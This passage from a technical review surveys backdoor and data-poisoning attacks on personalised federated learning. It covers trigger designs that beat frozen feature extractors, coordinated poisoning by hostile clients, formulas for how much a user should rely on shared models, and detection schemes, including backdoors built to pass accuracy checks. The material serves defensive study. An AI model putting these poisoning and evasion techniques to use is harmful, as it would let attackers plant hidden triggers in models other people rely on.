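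Most of these attackers can also do things that a volunteer sending samples to a shared corpus could not. The attackers in Ye and colleagues' study change the training procedure. PFedBA and Bad-PFL need a current copy of the shared model to keep adjusting the trigger. Someone poisoning a corpus before training starts would have to calculate the trigger on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Qin and colleagues' results are the closest match to that situation because their attacker altered only data.

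### Freezing the shared layers

Federated transfer learning reverses FedRep's arrangement. A server first trains the feature extractor, the layers that produce the internal description, on public data and then freezes it. The clients jointly train only the classifier. A hostile client can therefore train a false association into the shared classifier, but it cannot train the extractor to detect a new pattern.

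*Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one hostile client out of ten. Three fixed trigger patterns and a fourth that the attackers distributed in pieces all succeeded less than 5% of the time on four image datasets. An existing attack that optimises its trigger succeeded 10% to 31% of the time.

The researchers then designed a trigger for the frozen extractor. They used a heat map to find the part of each image that most influenced the network's output, and painted over it with a pattern designed to make the extractor produce features similar to those of the target class. This worked on 68.5% to 91.1% of images. A similarly generated pattern in a fixed corner worked on at most 32.3%, even with more poison, so position was crucial. On text, the attacker replaced the most influential words, which worked 93.4% of the time on a dataset of emotions and 71.4% on film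 reviews.

A trigger that covers the main object in a photograph is easier for a person to notice, and if it covers enough of the object, the picture no longer shows that object. Arazzi and colleagues made a fainter version that still succeeded on 84.4% of CIFAR-10 images. It is not clear how much of this success depends on the poisoned classifier and how much on the trigger replacing the parts of the image that show the correct answer.

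These experiments assume that the public data are clean. If an attacker had poisoned them, the server could freeze an extractor that already detects the trigger, and no client could retrain it. One hostile client might then need only a simple patch to connect the trigger to a label in the jointly trained classifier. Private classifiers would be safer in that case, for the same reason that FedRep resisted ordinary backdoors.

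### Which users the backdoor reaches

Most of these studies report an average over all honest clients, which can hide a group of users for whom the attack works very well. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, looked at clients individually. In their attack, CollaPois, the attacker trains a complete backdoored model $X$ and gives it to all the hostile clients. Whenever the server sends out the current parameters $\theta$, each hostile client returns the update $\psi\,(X-\theta)$, where $\psi$ is a random number that makes the updates look less alike. In the main experiments, $\psi$ was between 0.9 and 1.

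All the hostile updates pull towards the same point. Honest updates point in different directions when people's data differ, so they partly cancel out. Suppose that all updates would have the same length before the factor $\psi$, and that the honest ones together pull directly away from $X$. If each honest update lies at an angle $\beta$ to that combined pull, only the fraction $\cos\beta$ of it counts against the attacker. The hostile clients win the round if their share of all clients is at least

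$$\frac{\cos\beta}{\bar\psi+\cos\beta}$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the average of $\psi$. With $\bar\psi = 0.95$, the attacker needs about 34% of the clients when the angle is 60 degrees and 15% when it is 80 degrees. The bound that Lai and colleagues publish has the same form but with $1-\beta^2/2$ in place of the cosine. That approximation is poor for wide angles and gives less than 3% at 80 degrees.

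Both calculations describe a worst case, and the experiments needed fewer hostile clients. In a dataset of short texts, with 0.5% of clients hostile (28 out of 5,600) and defences switched on at the server, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time for 15% of the honest clients. Clients whose data resembled the attacker's were at greater risk, so an attacker who wanted to reach a particular group of users could try to collect data like theirs.

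Krum and another robust method weakened the CollaPois attack but reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 25 and 62 percentage points. Clipping and noise preserved more accuracy but left attack success rates as high as 92% and 89%. CollaPois is a model-poisoning attack, so these figures are weak evidence of what false samples alone could do.

Ye and colleagues found that differences between clients' data protect them. Their attack succeeded on 68.3% of CIFAR-10 images when clients had similar data but only 18.3% when the data differed greatly. Lai and colleagues' attack, CollaPois, was slightly more successful on the text dataset when the data differed greatly, at 83.3% compared with 79.9% for similar data. The results probably differ because of how clients shared their models. Ye and colleagues' clients kept their classifiers private, and different data produced different classifiers,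 which the attacker could not predict. Lai and colleagues' attackers moved the whole shared model, and differences between honest clients mainly weakened their combined resistance.

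## How far should a user rely on shared data when some of it is hostile?

A user should rely less on shared data as they collect more of their own, as they differ more from other users, and as more of those users are hostile. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this. The formula deals with average error, so it is useful against untargeted poisoning but guarantees nothing about backdoors.

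### Mixing two estimates

The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose each of $n$ clients wants to know its own user's typical walking pace, $\mu_i$, from $m$ noisy readings. The mean of those readings, $\hat y_i$, is right on average but unreliable when $m$ is small. Pooling everybody's means removes most of the noise, but the result describes other people too, and $f$ of the clients are hostile. The server therefore combines the means with a robust averaging rule $F$, and each client mixes the result with its own estimate:

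$$y_i^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat y_i + \lambda\,F(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the collaboration level (earlier it stood for a penalty on large weights). A client at level 0 learns alone, and a client at level 1 simply adopts the shared average. The best level depends on these quantities:

- $\sigma^2/m$ is the local noise, the variance of single readings divided by their number. It equals the average squared error of a client that learns alone.
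- $\lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between this user's true value and the honest users' average, and $\Delta^2$ is the mean of that squared distance over all honest users.
- $\kappa$ (kappa) limits the error that hostile clients can force on the shared average. The squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among the honest clients' estimates.

Leaving out a factor that is almost 1 when there are many honest clients, the formula is

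$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2/m + \lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}$$

This level minimises an upper bound on the expected squared error, but it does not always minimise the error itself. With no hostile clients, the bound is exactly three times the error, so the same level minimises both. When some clients are hostile, the level that minimises the error depends on what they send.

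### How far hostile clients can shift the average

A plain average has no finite $\kappa$, because a single client can send an arbitrarily large number. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved that no robust rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 hostile clients among 600, this bound is 0.25.

A small example shows why. Suppose 500 clients report 0 and 100 report 1. If the 100 are hostile, the honest clients all report 0, so the rule must return 0. But the 100 hostile clients could equally be among the 500 that report 0. The honest reports would then be 400 zeros and 100 ones, with an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. The rule receives the same reports in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the variance.

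The trimmed mean, a common rule that discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values before averaging, comes fairly close to this minimum when few clients are hostile. For two other common rules, the median and Krum, $\kappa$ stays around 1, up to a constant factor, however few clients are hostile. *Fixing by Mixing* corrects this by first replacing each client's value with the average of the $n-f$ values nearest to it.

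### The default setting worked through

In their standard simulation, Allouah and colleagues used 600 clients, 100 of them hostile, with 20 readings each. Single readings had a standard deviation of 15, and users' true values had a standard deviation of 2. The local noise is therefore $15^2/20 = 11.25$, and for a typical user both difference terms are about $2^2 = 4$. The formula then simplifies to

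$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\times\frac{11.25}{11.25+4}$$

The best level is 0.74 when $\kappa = 0$ and 0.61 when $\kappa = 0.2$. A $\kappa$ of 0.2 is slightly too favourable for this setting, because achieving it would require the best possible rule and no more than about 85 hostile clients. With 100 hostile clients, $\kappa$ is at least 0.25, and the best level at that minimum is 0.59.

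| Readings per client | Best level, $\kappa = 0$ | Best level, $\kappa = 0.2$ | Best level, $\kappa = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ten times as many readings would change the best level much more than 100 hostile clients would. For a typical user, the hostile clients only multiply the level by $1/(1+\kappa)$. If 0.1% of clients were hostile, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues used to represent realistic attacks, the minimum $\kappa$ would be about 0.001 and the best level would hardly change. In a large network of phones with a good averaging rule, the best level would depend almost entirely on how much data users have and how much they differ.

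The wrong level of collaboration can give a much higher error bound than learning alone. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and 20 readings each, the best level cuts the bound to 41% of its value for learning alone, and full collaboration cuts it to 69%. With 200 readings each, the best level cuts it to 82%, but full collaboration raises it to 469%.

A client also has to choose how much to rely on shared data without knowing how far its user is from the average. In the default setting with $\kappa = 0.25$, the best level is 0.75 for a user at the average and 0.36 for one two standard deviations away. A mean of 20 readings has a standard error of 3.4, which is larger than the spread between users, so it hardly helps the client tell whether its user is close to the average or far from it.

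The client could instead hold back some data and use it to test several levels of reliance on shared data. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) describes similar experiments, without attackers, in which clients held back a fifth of their data. According to the paper, the choice of level may be noisy when the held-back set is small. At that rate, a client with 20 readings would have only four to test on.

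### Simulations and classification tests

Allouah and colleagues compared the formula with simulations in which hostile clients sent values with the sign reversed. The best measured levels followed the predicted trends. When users were nearly alike, the best level was close to 1. With very noisy readings, it rose but never reached 1, as expected, because the formula cannot exceed $1/(1+\kappa)$. With 150 hostile clients, choosing the right level halved the error compared with learning alone. For that case, the formula gives a level of 0.49 and a 49% reduction in the bound.

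Reversing the sign is a crude attack, however. Honest users' true values were centred on 10, so the false values lay around −10, far from nearly all the honest ones. Hostile clients might have been harder to filter out if they had sent more plausible values.

For classifiers, the researchers derived a rougher formula. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the best level is

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{d/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2}$$

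with anything below 0 or above 1 rounded to the nearer limit. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the model, $\Phi$ measures how much the user's data differ from the honest clients' pooled data, and $G^2$ limits how much honest clients' gradients disagree. If $\Phi$ is larger than $\sqrt{d/m}$, the user should learn alone, whether or not anybody is hostile. Hostile clients appear only in the denominator, so they lower the level for users who would benefit from collaborating but do not change who those users are.

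The researchers tested this with 20 clients on two tasks: recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with a neural network, and detecting phishing websites with logistic regression. With nine hostile clients, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy on clients' own test data, even with robust averaging. On MNIST, when clients had little data and three or six were hostile, a level between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy.

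Honest clients did better learning alone than collaborating fully when many other clients were hostile and each honest client had plenty of data. In the phishing tests, as local datasets grew, learning alone became the better choice at a lower share of hostile clients.

These tests used far more hostile clients than a large phone network is likely to have. The proof for classifiers also assumes a strongly convex loss, which a neural network does not have, so the MNIST results support the general pattern but do not confirm the formula.

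The method is also impractical at that scale. Every client trains its own model and requests a gradient from all the others at each step, so 600 clients would need about 360,000 gradients per step. The researchers acknowledge this inefficiency and present the method mainly as a way to study the trade-off.

### Who can lean away from the shared model

Users with plenty of data are much better protected against general damage. Hostile clients contribute $\lambda^2\kappa(\sigma^2/m + \Delta^2)$ to the bound, leaving out its common factor of three. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and each client at its best level, this term is 1.33 when everyone has 20 readings and 0.04 when everyone has 200.

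New users can't protect themselves in this way, so the people with the most to gain from shared data are also the most exposed to poison in it. A client with 20 readings could avoid the hostile clients by choosing level 0, but its squared error would then be 11.25, far more than the damage it avoided. If the other clients have 200 readings each, the same reasoning gives this client a level of about 0.68 instead of 0.59, because the shared average is more accurate.

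Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues measured crossovers at about 20 samples for retraining and 163 for purely local training. Both would presumably have come at fewer samples if the shared model had been poisoned.

Protection also varies between groups of users. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025) studies clients that belong to $k$ equally large groups, each with its own true average. Each client has one reading, and its average squared error would be 1 if it learned alone. Hostile clients can outnumber the honest members of any one group even when they are a small share of all clients.

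Suppose there are 100 groups, and as many hostile clients as there are members in ten of those groups. The researchers proved that the average error must be at least 0.02 in the worst case, and their method keeps it to roughly 0.1 if the groups are far enough apart and have many members. The error is very uneven because the attacker does best by concentrating on a few groups. Members of those groups have to rely on their own reading, which has an error close to 1, while most other users have an error close to 0. The server sends clients an estimate of how accurate each group's average is, so they can tell when to ignore it.

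### Steering other people's models with false data

The hostile clients in Allouah and colleagues' theory can send any update they like. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in one common setting, someone who can only supply false samples is not much weaker. ("Byzantine" clients can behave in any way.) In that setting, each user trains a personal model with a penalty for differing from the shared one, the loss is convex, and a user who supplies enough data eventually gets the model that fits it.

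The proof turns hostile updates into false data in two steps. First, if the hostile updates settle into a steady pull on the shared model, some fixed fake personal model would exert nearly the same pull. Second, the attacker labels a large number of inputs as that fake model would. Training on these samples produces the fake model, which then pulls on the shared model through the ordinary program. The result covers linear and logistic regression, as well as the last layer of a neural network if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can create inputs with the internal representations they need.

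How far one user can steer the others depends on the penalty. With a squared penalty, as in pFedMe, the shared model is the average of the personal models. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their personal parameters stay at 0. To move the shared parameter to 1, an attacker needs a personal parameter of 11, since $(10\times 0 + 11)/11 = 1$. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a single user can bring the shared model to any target in this way.

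In a test on MNIST, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and an attacker wanted every digit classified as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. Against the 60,000 honest images, 2,000 fabricated ones were enough to relabel the digits completely. The fabricated images had pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple check would catch. A version of the attack with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed many more images.

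The attack mainly targeted the shared model, but a variant that used hostile updates also steered the average of the other users' personal models. Users with large datasets are less at risk because they can mostly disregard the shared model.

A penalty that grows with the distance between the models, instead of the squared distance, gave good protection. It sets a fixed limit on how hard any user can pull, however extreme their model. With this penalty, the same attack, carried out with hostile updates, failed against the ten honest users.

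Robust averaging also limits the damage from false data, but cannot eliminate that damage. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that false data alone can force an error proportional to the hostile share of clients times a measure of how much honest clients differ. The best defences against hostile updates reach the same limit, so a developer who expects only false data gains little from a weaker defence. The paper also finds that, when users differ a lot, a given share of false samples does more harm if it fills a few users' datasets than if it is spread over everyone's.

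Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that the 2022 proof of equivalence does not extend to training with robust averaging. For one such averaging rule, they found that hostile updates can widen the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data more than any false data can. Their proof requires at least a third of clients to be hostile, but in a simulation with 15 clients, the difference also appeared when fewer than a third were hostile.

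Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition either, but they may still be vulnerable. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) computed samples that reproduce the effect of hostile gradients. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

### Low average error does not exclude a backdoor

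The formula for the collaboration level comes from a bound on a user's average error. A backdoor can leave that error unchanged, so a user could choose the best possible level and still have a model that the attacker can control.

The linear model of the three-tap backdoor makes this concrete. In the method for classifiers, each client follows a mixture of its own gradient and the shared one. The user's own traces contain no taps, so they contribute nothing to the gradient for the trigger weight $v$. If the shared gradient for $v$ is $g$, the mixture is

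$$(1-\lambda)\times 0 + \lambda g = \lambda g$$

This is zero only where $g$ is zero, which is roughly where $v$ would settle under full collaboration. A lower level of collaboration slows the backdoor's growth but does not make it weaker in the end, unless the user chooses level 0 or stops training early.

Mixing the parameters of two finished models would work better. At a level of 0.18, a trigger weight of 1 in the shared model becomes 0.18 in the personal one, below the threshold of 0.5 needed to make it classify sitting as jogging. But an attacker who expected this could plant a weight of 3, which would become 0.54 and pass the threshold.

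Robust averaging could stop this backdoor earlier. Honest clients all send a gradient of zero for $v$, so a trimmed mean would discard the attackers' values. In neural networks, where the trigger has no parameter of its own, keeping some layers private usually worked better against ordinary backdoors than robust averaging.

### Testing a downloaded model on the device

A device could test a shared model on its user's data before accepting it. *BaFFLe* (2020) proposed this for federated learning, with clients voting on whether to accept each new version. Such a test should catch heavy general damage. But *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had already described how one participant could replace the shared model with a backdoored one that was just as accurate on its main task. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) likewise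 objects that a careful attacker can pass *BaFFLe* and similar checks by keeping the model accurate on validation data.

More local data helps only a little. If one ordinary trace in a thousand contained three taps, a user with 100 traces would have about a 10% chance of having at least one. The model's wrong answer on that trace would look like any other mistake.

Clients can reliably test for a hidden pattern when they planted it themselves. El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2026) used this in *Poison to Detect* to expose a dishonest server that secretly leaves everyone else's updates out of the average it returns to one client. That client's model then memorises the client's data, and the server can extract private information from it more easily. To detect the omission, the client adds a faint secret pattern to its update. Honest averaging dilutes the pattern, so if it comes back at nearly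 full strength, the server has probably ignored the other clients.

With one targeted client among five, the check worked from the first round, with 75% accuracy on MNIST and 100% on four other image datasets. When the server averaged three targeted clients together, their patterns diluted one another and the check failed on every dataset except MNIST. El Mestari and colleagues also tested markers made from flipped labels and from a backdoor trigger. All three methods require the client to know its own marker, so none of them checks for a trigger planted by a stranger.

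Other methods examine the inside of the model instead of counting its mistakes. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients run one another's models on their own data, inside protected hardware, and look for unusual changes in the outputs of the hidden layers. This could reveal a backdoor that does not affect accuracy, but it requires separate models from many clients to compare, so it would not work on a phone that downloads only one finished model.

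Full access to the downloaded model is not enough either. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned samples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that sets it off. This takes as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. An investigator might collect them after an attack, but an ordinary user has almost none.

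If the attacker controls the training itself, even that guarantee disappears. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect. For some kinds of model, this holds even when the tester can inspect all the parameters and the training data.
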